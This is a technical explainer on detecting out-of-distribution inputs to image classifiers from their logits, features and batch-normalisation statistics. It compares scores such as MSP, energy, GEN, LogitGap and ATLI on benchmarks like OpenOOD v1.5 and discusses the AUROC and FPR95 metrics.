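# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs from a neural network's own activations and logits, and what it costs at inference

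## What an internal indicator is and how it is judged

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from the data a machine-learning model learned from. An ordinary image classifier has no way to abstain. If it has ten classes, it returns one of the ten for every image, including random noise and photographs of things that belong to none of them. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, gave the problem roughly its present form, with a set of standard tests and a baseline detector that uses only the largest probability in the classifier's output. Much of the later work reads further inside the network. On the way to its answer a network computes a great many intermediate numbers, and a detector can condense some of them into a single number per input, the indicator,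 which should be low for familiar inputs and high for unusual ones. (Some papers use the opposite sign; flipping it changes nothing else.)

### From pixels to an answer

Take a classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. One image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it enters the network as 3,072 numbers. The first layer turns these into a new set of numbers, its activations. The second layer does the same to the output of the first, and so on. Near the end comes the vector of penultimate features, u, which in a ResNet-18 (a common small image network) has 512 entries. The last linear layer holds a weight vector wₖ and an offset bₖ for each class k, and computes one number per class, the logit:

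zₖ = wₖ · u + bₖ

The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With three classes and logits of 4, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, and the classifier predicts the first class.

A detector can use values from any point in this chain, but the later steps discard information. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the overall level of the logits cannot be recovered from them. The last linear layer discards more because it maps 512 features to ten logits, so quite different feature vectors can produce identical logits.

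Someone who sees only a network's output gets a label, perhaps with probabilities. White-box access means they can also read the network's structure, weights and internal activations. Begon and Geurts use this access in *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning*, where they define an indicator as a function h(x) of the input x, the weights and the outputs of all the layers, and reject an input when h(x) exceeds a threshold. They note that the ideal indicator would be the probability density of x among OOD inputs divided by its density among familiar ones. Nobody knows the first density before deployment, so every practical indicator is a substitute for that ratio.

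### What counts as out of distribution

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, a new photograph of a truck from the same collection is ID. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution. In most benchmarks, this means that it shows a class absent from the training data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, gives the example of a car shown to a classifier of animals. Its formal definition requires the two distributions to be almost disjoint: for any share below 100%, some region of possible inputs and labels must hold more than that share of the OOD distribution and practically none of the ID distribution.

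Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training classes. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, an example is a picture of an apple or a bottle from CIFAR-100, a dataset with the same image format and source. Far-OOD inputs, such as house numbers or close-ups of textures, do not resemble the training classes.

Covariate shift is a change in how inputs look while the classes stay the same, as in a blurry photograph of a dog. Such a photograph does, strictly, come from a different distribution than sharp ones, but Zhang and colleagues count it as ID because "dog" is still the right answer and a detector that rejects the image discards that answer. They criticise another evaluation library, PyTorch-OOD, for favouring detectors that flag such images. The choice is less obvious in deployment. Begon and Geurts list faulty equipment among the causes of OOD inputs, and mention an operator who wants to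 discard images with unusual lighting because the model was not built to handle them. Whether a detector should flag a blurry dog depends on what the operator wants it for, and that choice can change how well the same indicator scores.

### Why networks can be confident on unfamiliar inputs

A network's "confidence" usually means its largest softmax probability. Training pushes the correct logit above the others on training images but doesn't directly constrain the logits on other inputs, and the exponential in the softmax turns a modest gap between logits into near-certainty. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that multiplying almost any input by a larger and larger factor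 drives confidence toward 100% in networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative activations with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region the logits are a linear function of the input. As the factor increases, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to the factor.

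The theorem does not apply directly to images, since pixel values have an upper limit. Hein and colleagues had to scale noise up by a median factor of 8.1 before a CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence, and the result was usually no longer a valid image. Without any scaling, the same network was still fairly confident on unfamiliar inputs, averaging 0.800 on house numbers and 0.825 on noise, compared with 0.949 on its own test images.

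Confidence does fall on unfamiliar inputs, but by less than one would want. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, explain the fall by treating a deep network as a filter for the features that distinguish its training classes. An image without those features tends to produce weaker activations, or activations in unusual combinations, and both tend to lower the confidence. They also found that when confidence fails, runaway extrapolation of the kind in the theorem is less often the cause than overlap, where the penultimate features of OOD images land among those of ID images. Overlap is a more serious problem for internal indicators than the extrapolation in the theorem, because it limits every indicator that uses only the penultimate layer. Newer networks still have the problem. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), a study of 56 image models,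 describes confident errors on OOD inputs as frequent.

### What data a detector needs

Most internal indicators are used in post-hoc methods, which add a detector to a trained network without retraining it. These methods vary widely in what else they require.

The least demanding indicators need only the network's weights. Begon and Geurts call this setting "sample-free" and note that the original data may be unavailable because it is private, too large, lost, or held by a company that doesn't want to share it with competitors. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also cite privacy as the reason for a detector that doesn't need training data.

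Other detectors need ID data. Typically, the operator runs training images through the trained network once and stores statistics of their features, such as the average feature vector of each class. The detector then compares each new input with these statistics. This requires one-time computation before deployment and memory for the stored statistics, in addition to the extra computation for each input.

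The most demanding detectors need example OOD data, either to learn to separate it from in-distribution data or to train the network itself. Begon and Geurts fitted a linear detector of the first kind for comparison and found it nearly perfect on easy tasks and almost always the best on hard ones. But its OOD training and test examples came from the same dataset, which they call a clearly ideal situation. OOD inputs caused by human mistakes or broken sensors are hard to sample in advance.

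Surveys often sort methods by timing instead. Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, distinguish inference-time methods, calibration-time methods (which compute statistics after training) and training-time methods. *AP-OOD* (2026) puts all post-hoc methods in one group and methods that train on auxiliary outliers in a separate group. Readers therefore can't tell from the label "post-hoc" alone whether a detector needs no data or a pass over the whole training set.

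In the sample-free setting, an indicator may need no data, but choosing its threshold generally requires some, because an operator needs ID inputs to find a threshold that accepts 95% of them. Begon and Geurts suggest collecting and labelling a few inputs after deployment. If that isn't possible, an operator with a good estimate of the proportion of OOD inputs can reject that proportion of the stream, starting with the inputs that have the highest indicator values.

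### AUROC and FPR95

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well an indicator separates OOD from ID inputs without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of ID inputs flagged as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the chance that a random OOD input has a higher indicator value than a random ID input, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Suppose three ID inputs have values 1, 2 and 4, and two OOD inputs have values 3 and 5. The OOD input has the higher value in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%.

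FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold where the true-positive rate is 95%. Papers differ on whether OOD or ID inputs count as positive, so the name covers two different measurements. If OOD inputs are positive, the threshold flags 95% of them, and FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged. If ID inputs are positive, the threshold accepts 95% of them, and FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted.

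FPR95 has two definitions, depending on whether OOD or ID counts as positive. Zhang and colleagues count OOD as positive in OpenOOD v1.5, so their FPR95 is a false-alarm rate, the share of ID samples mistaken for OOD. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, do the same. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) use FPR95 for the share of OOD samples mistaken for ID. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues point out in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) that papers cite one another while switching between the two definitions without saying so.

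FPR95 can change greatly depending on which group is treated as positive. Suppose an indicator is normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on ID inputs and mean 3 and standard deviation 2 on OOD inputs. Its AUROC is 91%. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, the detector misses 25% of OOD inputs. At the threshold that flags 95% of OOD inputs, it also flags 61% of ID inputs. A paper could report either 25% or 61% as this detector's FPR95, though the two figures would be equal if the standard deviations were. AUROC avoids this ambiguity because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel show, it stays the same when the positive group is swapped and the sign of the score is reversed.

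Neither metric depends on how common OOD inputs are, but the value of an alarm does. Consider 10,000 inputs of which 100 are OOD, and a detector that accepts 95% of ID inputs and catches 60% of OOD inputs (an FPR95 of 40% with ID as positive):

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID inputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| OOD inputs | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 555 | 9,445 | 10,000 |

Only 60 of the 555 alarms are genuine, about one in nine. If half of the 10,000 inputs were OOD, the same detector at the same threshold would raise 3,000 genuine alarms and 250 false ones, so 92% of its alarms would be genuine. Some papers therefore also report the AUPR (area under the precision-recall curve), which takes into account the share of alarms that are genuine. However, the AUPR depends on the mix of inputs in the test set, which may be very different from the mix in deployment.

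### How OpenOOD v1.5 is built

OpenOOD v1.5 supports 40 methods and runs them on common data. Before it, papers chose their own OOD datasets, and some tuned their detectors on the very OOD images they then used for testing. The benchmark has four standard settings:

| ID dataset | Networks | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
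| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50, ViT-B-16, Swin-T | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

ImageNet-1K has 1.2 million training photographs in a thousand classes, and ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset that needs less computing power. Zhang and colleagues trained the ResNet-18 networks three times for each method. For ImageNet-1K they used already trained networks, namely the larger ResNet-50 and two vision transformers, a newer type of image network.

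In the CIFAR settings, the test sets are divided into near and far by image content. The near sets show objects, as CIFAR does, and the far sets show digits (MNIST and SVHN), textures or scenes. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images whose content overlapped with the CIFAR classes. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for a split by meaning, so they grouped its test sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. This placed SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 further ImageNet categories, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-picked images, in the near-OOD group. A gap between near and far scores on ImageNet is therefore partly a result of this grouping method.

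Many detectors have adjustable settings. OpenOOD v1.5 chooses them by trying several values on held-out ID and OOD validation images and keeping the one with the best AUROC. The OOD validation images share no classes with the OOD test images, which prevents the worst kind of leak. But they come from Tiny ImageNet and OpenImage-O, which also supply test images, so a detector described as needing only ID data may still benefit from example OOD data.

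A second, "full-spectrum" version of the two ImageNet settings adds images with covariate shift to the ID side: 10,000 images with blur, noise and other corruptions from ImageNet-C, images in different artistic styles from ImageNet-R, and a newly collected ImageNet test set, ImageNet-V2. The OOD test sets stay the same, and flagging a blurry photo of a dog as OOD counts as an error.

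## Scores computed from the logits

The scores that need the least extra computation use only the logits, which the classifier already computes. The standard ones below are for K classes with logits zₖ and softmax probabilities pₖ. Each is signed so that a higher value means the input is more likely OOD, and all logarithms are natural.

| Indicator | Formula |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | −maxₖ pₖ |
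| Entropy | −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ |
| Maximum logit | −maxₖ zₖ |
| Energy | −log Σₖ exp(zₖ) |
| Generalised entropy (GEN) | Σ pₖ^γ (1 − pₖ)^γ over the M largest probabilities |

### Maximum softmax probability and entropy

MSP, the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, relies only on correctly classified inputs tending to rank above misclassified and OOD ones by probability. This ranking carried over to text, though unevenly. For a classifier that judges whether film reviews are positive, MSP separated product reviews from film reviews with an AUROC of 95%. The AUROC was 75% for a newsgroup classifier given five topics left out of its training data, and only 61% for a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text and given weblogs. The weblogs were close in style to the newspaper, and the tagger's average confidence on them was 93%. Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set,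 and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described MSP as a general-purpose baseline that is not easy to beat.

Entropy is computed from the whole probability distribution. It is zero when one class has all the probability and log K when every class has the same share. It behaves much like MSP. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried a score equivalent to entropy and found that its results correlated highly with MSP's. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) compares the two scores on networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the usual loss. Entropy reached an AUROC of 86.2% on CIFAR-100 images and MSP reached 86.1%. On images of house numbers, they reached 88.4% and 88.2%. That 0.2-point gap is far smaller than the variation between training runs that differed only in their random seed, which gave entropy's AUROC on house numbers a standard deviation of 3.4 points.

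### What the softmax discards

Suppose a three-class network produces logits (10, 2, 1) for one input and (5, −3, −4) for another. Each logit in the second set is 5 lower than in the first, so the softmax output is the same for both.

| | (10, 2, 1) | (5, −3, −4) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| Entropy | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Maximum-logit indicator | −10 | −5 |
| Energy | −10.0005 | −5.0005 |

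Any score computed from the probabilities is the same for these inputs. Maximum logit and energy both indicate that the second is less familiar, but this is justified only if the overall level of the logits is related to familiarity.

Energy scores can separate two inputs that receive nearly the same softmax probability. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a CIFAR-10 network assigned a probability of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 test image and 0.99 to an image of a house number. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11, respectively.

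The softmax also makes MSP less reliable when classes resemble one another, because it splits the probability between them. If a network has separate classes for huskies and malamutes, a photograph of a husky might produce logits of (10, 10, 0). The largest probability would be only 50%, so MSP would rate the photograph as far more suspicious than the input with logits (5, −3, −4). Maximum logit would rate it as less suspicious. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed maximum logit for this reason in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes have little in common, its average AUROC was 90.22%, against 90.08% for MSP. For a ResNet-50 trained on the 365 scene types of Places365, it raised the average from 76.0% to 85.8%. Most of that gain came from artificial blobs (72% to 98%) and textures (65% to 79%). On photographs of scene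 types outside the training set, probably the most realistic test, AUROC rose from 61% to 64%.

Maximum logit also suits networks that can assign several labels to one image, whose class probabilities need not sum to one. Hendrycks and colleagues found that applying a softmax to such a network lowered AUROC by 19.6 points on MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes.

But scores that depend on the overall level of the logits can also perform worse than softmax. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. With ImageNet as the ID data and three far-OOD sets, the softmax score averaged an AUROC of 90.7%, against 83.8% for maximum logit and 79.7% for energy. The top logit averaged 30.8 on ImageNet images and 28.7 on textures, while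 the remaining logits averaged 17.3 and 18.9. This suggests that logits were higher overall on texture images, which partly offset the drop in their top logit. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so such a shift doesn't affect it.

### Energy and its relation to the other scores

The energy score is close to the maximum logit by construction. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes negative energy as a smooth approximation of the largest logit. Negative energy always exceeds the largest logit, but by at most log K, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. The difference is greatest when many logits are nearly tied for the largest.

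Liu and colleagues relate energy to MSP through an identity:

log maxₖ pₖ = energy + maxₖ zₖ

Familiar inputs tend to have low energy and a high maximum logit. The log of the softmax score is the sum of the two, so part of the signal cancels. "Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" (Liu et al., 2020) argues that this makes the softmax score unsuitable for OOD detection.

They also argue that energy reflects how probable an input is under the training distribution. The usual training loss for an image of class y is −z_y + log Σₖ exp(zₖ). Each training step pushes the correct logit up and all the others down, by the same total amount. Energy depends mostly on the largest logit, which is usually the correct one on training images, so training tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs. This link is weaker than an estimate of probability density, because adding the same number to all of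 an image's logits changes its energy but not its loss. The loss alone therefore cannot set the energy to the right level.

In the paper's main test, on a CIFAR-10 network and six OOD sets, energy cut the average FPR95 (the share of OOD inputs accepted) from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose much less, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on textures (88.5% to 85.2%) and house numbers (91.9% to 91.0%). Energy therefore helped at the threshold FPR95 measures but was not uniformly better across thresholds.

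Zhang and colleagues' later results on OpenOOD v1.5 are similarly mixed. Each cell gives the AUROC in per cent on near-OOD and then far-OOD inputs. The second row is MSP after temperature scaling, explained below.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 / 90.7 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| MSP, temperature-scaled | 88.1 / 91.0 | 83.7 / 90.8 | 77.1 / 87.6 |
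| Maximum logit | 87.5 / 91.1 | 82.9 / 91.1 | 76.5 / 89.6 |
| Energy | 87.6 / 91.2 | 82.5 / 90.9 | 75.9 / 89.5 |

Using the level of the logits helps mainly with far-OOD inputs, and the benefit is clear only on ImageNet-1K. On near-OOD inputs, the temperature-scaled softmax performs slightly better in all three settings.

The choice of network matters at least as much. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores on ImageNet networks, averaging FPR95 over six OOD sets. MSP was best on a ResNet-50d (77.8%, against 80.3% for maximum logit and 86.1% for energy). The order was reversed on MobileNetV3, a small network for phones, with energy at 64.3%, maximum logit at 66.4% and MSP at 75.0%. Maximum logit was narrowly best on a Swin Transformer. The paper's explanation is that the three scores treat the lower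 logits differently. High values there raise an input's familiarity score under energy, lower it under MSP and have no effect under maximum logit. The best score therefore depends on how a given network's lower logits respond to unfamiliar inputs.

### Generalised entropy

*GEN* (Liu, Lochman and Zach, 2023) computes a score from the predicted class probabilities by summing p^γ(1 − p)^γ over the classes, with γ between 0 and 1. DEEL-AI's software documentation, *Generalized Entropy*, gives 0.1 as the paper's proposed value. An exponent this small gives small probabilities a lot of weight. For example, suppose two predictions both give the top class 90%, but one puts the remaining 10% on a single rival and the other spreads it evenly over ten. MSP is the same for both, while entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.56 and GEN rises from 1.6 to 7.1.

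The same sensitivity explains why GEN uses only the M largest probabilities. With γ at 0.1, a class with a probability of one in a million adds 0.25 to the sum, so 900 such classes would add about 226 and outweigh the rest of the sum. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives sensitivity and numerical stability as the reasons for this limit when there are many classes.

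GEN cannot separate the two inputs in the worked example, because it uses only their probabilities, which are identical. Maximum logit and energy can separate them, but GEN did better across the six ImageNet networks of Shijo and colleagues. Its average AUROC was 85.3%, compared with 82.1% for MSP, 81.9% for maximum logit and 80.7% for energy. On those networks, MSP therefore seems to be hurt more by ignoring how the smaller probabilities are spread than by losing the level of the logits. *GEN* presents the score as working with any trained softmax classifier and needing no training data.

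### Temperature

A temperature T divides every logit before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Temperatures (T) above 1 flatten the probabilities. For the logits (10, 2, 1), the largest probability is 99.95% at T = 1, 73% at T = 5 and 33.5% at T = 1,000. Raising the temperature can change how inputs rank by confidence, though it never changes the predicted class. For example, one input's top logit might lead its two rivals by 6 each, and another's by 5 and 15. The first input has the higher confidence at T = 1, where the closest rival matters most, but the second has the higher confidence at a high temperature, where the leads over all rivals count about equally.

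The limit is easy to work out. When T is much larger than the logits, exp(z/T) is approximately 1 + z/T, and so

maxₖ pₖ ≈ (1/K) · (1 + (maxₖ zₖ − z̄)/T)

where z̄ is the average of all K logits. K and T are the same for every input, so the softmax score now ranks inputs by the largest logit minus the average logit. This is the sense in which a very hot softmax behaves like a normalised logit.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the detector ODIN, adds one more term to the approximation. Let U₁ be the average lead of the top logit over the others and U₂ the average squared lead. The softmax score then increases with U₁ − U₂/(2T). ID images tend to have a larger U₁, which helps detection. But among images with similar U₁, the ID ones tend to have a much larger U₂, which lowers their scores. Raising T shrinks the U₂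 term, but has no further benefit once that term is negligible.

*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports that later researchers saw ODIN's temperature as a way to get from softmax scores back to logit space, and developed maximum-logit scores as a result. Temperature restores only the size of the gaps between logits, so the two inputs in the worked example, which have identical gaps, get the same score at every temperature.

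Temperature scaling usually means a milder operation from work on calibration, which chooses T on labelled ID data so that the model's confidence matches its accuracy. It improved on plain MSP in every setting of the OpenOOD table above, by up to 2.3 points.

Energy can also be computed with a temperature, as −T log Σₖ exp(zₖ/T). Liu, Owens and colleagues found that raising T from 1 to 1,000 made the energies of ID and OOD inputs harder to distinguish, so they recommend T = 1. A possible reason, based on the same approximation, is that energy at high T is roughly a constant minus the average logit. Liang and colleagues observe that ID and OOD inputs often have similar average logits.

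### LogitGap

Two methods from 2025 try to get more out of the lower logits. Liang and colleagues start from the observation that ID inputs tend to have a higher top logit and lower remaining logits than OOD inputs. On a CIFAR-10 network, the top logit averaged 9.0 on test images and 5.5 on house numbers, while the other nine averaged −0.1 and 0.8. Their score, LogitGap, is the average distance between the top logit and the next ones. With the logits sorted from largest to smallest as z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎ and so on, the indicator is

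−(1/(N−1)) · Σ (z₍₁₎ − z₍ⱼ₎), for j from 2 to N

N sets how many logits to use. Classes unrelated to the image produce low logits that are similar for ID and OOD inputs, and with a thousand classes there are hundreds of these. The simple rule is to take the top 20% of classes, or 50% when there are only ten or twenty. The adaptive rule makes artificial OOD examples from 100 ID images by mixing the features of images from different classes and usually adding random noise. It then uses the N for which the average of the second to Nth logits differs most between the ID images and the artificial examples. This gives N = 88 on ImageNet, where real OOD data would have led to values between 90 and 110.

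If N includes every class, LogitGap is the U₁ of the ODIN analysis and ranks inputs exactly as a softmax with infinite temperature does. Consistent with this, when LogitGap used almost all of CLIP's thousand logits, its FPR95 on three OOD sets was 79.7%, 75.9% and 81.0%, nearly the same as the softmax score's. The improvement on CLIP therefore comes from dropping the lowest logits. In a test on audio recordings, however, restricting the softmax to the same top logits did not help, so truncation is not always enough.

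The theoretical case for LogitGap is weaker than the experimental one. Liang and colleagues state a theorem that LogitGap has an FPR no higher than that of the softmax score when T exceeds 2(K−1), or 1,998 for a thousand classes. Their proof requires T to exceed that value multiplied by a ratio greater than one, so the stated condition is not sufficient. They also motivate the method with two sets of logits that have the same top probability, 70%, despite different magnitudes. LogitGap hardly separates them either (1.540 against 1.543), because it also ignores the overall level of the logits.

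Average AUROC in their main comparisons was as follows, in per cent:

| Network and ID data | MSP | Maximum logit | LogitGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, ImageNet, semantic shift | 77.2 | 77.0 | 79.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, ImageNet, far-OOD | 90.7 | 83.8 | 90.8 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 89.8 | 89.9 | 90.6 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 78.6 | 80.1 | 80.3 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 84.6 | 84.3 | 84.7 |

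The "semantic shift" row uses three OOD sets chosen to differ from ImageNet more in content than in appearance. LogitGap always does at least as well as maximum logit on these averages, but on ordinary classifiers it gains less than a point. Its advantage looks larger in FPR95, with 34.9% on CIFAR-10 against 48.2% for maximum logit. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper's description of its metrics defines FPR95 as the share of OOD inputs accepted, while its proof defines it as the share of ID inputs rejected.

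### ATLI

LogitGap always subtracts the lower logits. The MobileNetV3 result, where energy beat MSP, suggests that subtracting them is the wrong choice for some networks. ATLI (Adaptive Top-k Logits Integration), the method of Shijo and colleagues, chooses which logits to use and the sign of each separately for each network. It selects logits by rank, so the 190th-largest logit may belong to different classes in different images.

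The setup begins with artificial OOD examples of two kinds in equal number. One kind blends two training images from different classes half and half. The other consists of penultimate features drawn from the unlikely regions of a single Gaussian distribution fitted to the training features. ATLI then treats every rank as a small detector in its own right, scores it by AUROC minus FPR95 on these examples, and keeps the best 10%, or 100 ranks for ImageNet. A rank gets a plus sign if its logit is on average at least as high on training images as on the artificial OOD examples, and a minus sign otherwise. The indicator for a new input is

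−[ z̃₍₁₎ + (1/|R|) · Σ sᵢ z̃₍ᵢ₎ ], for ranks i in R

where R is the set of chosen ranks, sᵢ is the sign, and z̃₍ᵢ₎ is the ith-largest logit after subtracting that rank's mean on the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. The detector has to store only these few numbers for each chosen rank.

Across six ImageNet networks and six OOD sets, ATLI averaged an AUROC of 86.9% and an FPR95 of 47.8%, compared with 81.9% and 54.5% for maximum logit and 85.3% and 50.5% for GEN. ATLI had a lower FPR95 than maximum logit on every network, but on MobileNetV3 the difference was only one point, and plain energy had a lower FPR95 than both. A thousand training images were enough to set up ATLI, giving an average FPR95 of 48.1%.

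It is less clear how much the adaptation contributes. Using ranks 10 to 80 for every network gave almost the same average AUROC (86.8%) with a somewhat higher FPR95 (50.2%), and it beat the adaptive choice on MobileNetV3. But this comparison favors the fixed range, because Shijo and colleagues picked it after looking at results on real OOD data. ATLI also depends heavily on its artificial examples. With only Gaussian examples, its average AUROC fell to 77.2%, below that of maximum logit, and its AUROC on the ResNet-50d was 51.4%, hardly better than guessing.

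### Unfamiliar inputs and the network's own mistakes

A classifier also gives wrong answers on familiar inputs, and an operator usually wants to avoid acting on those too. Hendrycks and Gimpel designed MSP to detect both these errors and out-of-distribution inputs. It separated a CIFAR-10 network's errors from its correct answers with an AUROC of 93%. With the part-of-speech tagger, MSP barely distinguished weblogs from newspaper text, but it detected the tagger's errors on newspaper text with an AUROC of 96%.

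Scores that do better on OOD inputs can be much worse at this. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) measured both abilities on a ResNet-50 that misclassified 19% of its ID test images:

| AUROC (%) | Own errors | OOD inputs, average |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| Entropy | 90.1 | 91.8 |
| Energy | 82.1 | 92.1 |

The husky image has two high logits because it fits two known classes about equally well. Energy and maximum logit therefore correctly score it as familiar, although the predicted class has about an even chance of being wrong. MSP flags the image as OOD, which a benchmark for OOD detection counts as a false alarm.

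The better score therefore depends on the mix of inputs. If 50 of every 1,000 inputs to this network are OOD, it would also misclassify about 180 of the 950 familiar ones. Switching from MSP to energy would raise AUROC by one point on the 50 OOD inputs and lower it by eight points on the 180 errors. Entropy looks like the better compromise here, since it gets most of energy's advantage on OOD inputs while losing 0.3 points on the network's own errors.

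## Indicators that need only the weights: feature geometry, gradients and batch-normalisation statistics

A detector with white-box access to a network can use the penultimate features, the weights, the statistics stored in normalisation layers, and derivatives of the output, as well as the logits. None of these requires training data.

### Small gradients on familiar inputs

Most of these indicators rely on the expectation that a well-trained network will have probabilities close to the correct answer, and a small gradient, on most ID inputs. Nothing in training makes this true of OOD inputs. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, and training follows it to lower the loss. For an image of class y, the slope of the usual loss with respect to logit zⱼ is pⱼ − yⱼ, where yⱼ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The slopes for all the weights, in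 every layer, are combinations of these K differences, so they tend to be small when the probabilities are close to the correct answer.

A detector can't compute this gradient for a new input because the correct class is unknown, so Begon and Geurts look for quantities that must be high or low when the gradient is small. MSP and entropy are two such quantities, since the gradient is small only when one class has nearly all the probability. The argument assumes that the network is good at its task. Begon and Geurts expect the indicators to do worse on a network with too little capacity, because it may reach a point where the gradient is small but the loss is still high.

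### The geometry of a logit

For the predicted class k, the logit can be written as

zₖ = wₖ · u + bₖ = ‖wₖ‖ ‖u‖ cos α + bₖ

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and α is the angle between the features u and the class's weight vector wₖ. When the classes are balanced, ‖wₖ‖ and bₖ are nearly the same for every class. A high logit then requires a long feature vector, a small angle, or both. Begon and Geurts define an indicator for each part and for their combinations:

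| Indicator | Formula |
|---|---|
| NORM | −‖u‖ |
| ANG | 1 − cos α |
| PROJ | −‖u‖ cos α |
| ACT | −wₖ · u |

ACT is the maximum-logit indicator without the offset, and PROJ is ACT divided by the length of wₖ.

Three more indicators, NORM+, ACT+ and ANG++, keep only the features to which wₖ gives a positive weight. In networks with ReLU units the penultimate features are never negative, but only 36% to 43% of the last-layer weights in the study's CIFAR networks are positive. An input can therefore be assigned to class k mainly because its features lower the other logits, with little evidence for k itself. The three indicators are meant to expose such cases.

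Suppose wₖ = (2, 1, −2) and u = (2, 2, 1), both of length 3. Their dot product is 4, so ACT is −4, PROJ is −1.33 and ANG is 1 − 4/9 = 0.56. Without the third feature, which has a negative weight, the dot product is 6 and the cosine is 0.95, so ACT+ is −6 and ANG++ is 0.05. On the two features with positive weights, u and wₖ point in almost the same direction, which ANG does not show. Doubling u would double ACT and PROJ but leave ANG and ANG++ unchanged.

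ClaFR, a method by Wang and colleagues, uses the last layer's weights differently. The weight vectors of K classes span a subspace of at most K dimensions, and the part of u outside it has no effect on the logits. ClaFR derives this subspace from the weights alone, projects u onto it, and uses the reconstruction error as the indicator.

### Batch-normalisation statistics

A convolutional network's layers produce channels, each of which is a grid of values showing how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the image. A batch-normalisation layer standardises every value z in a channel,

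y = (z − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

and then applies a learned scaling and offset. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. During training, μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance over the current batch of images, and the layer keeps a running average of both. After training, the layer uses the stored averages for every input. A network distributed without its training data therefore still contains summary statistics of that data. *Detecting Out-of-distribution Examples via Class-conditional Impressions Reappearing* (2023) also uses these averages in place of statistics computed from training images.

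The standardised values have mean 0 and variance 1 over ID data, but not necessarily over OOD data. *ReAct* (2021) found that applying the stored statistics to OOD images can cause abnormally high activations, which disappear if the layer uses statistics from a batch of those OOD images instead. Such activations could lengthen the feature vector, which would make NORM less effective.

Begon and Geurts measure the mismatch on a single image. For each channel, they compute the mean M and standard deviation S of y over all positions. Their indicators then average over all channels:

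| Indicator | Average over channels of |
|---|---|
| DMS | M² |
| DMS-AOS | the mean of y² |
| DSS | (S − 1)² |
| DSS-EXT | 1 if the variance falls in the outer 10% of its expected distribution, otherwise 0 |

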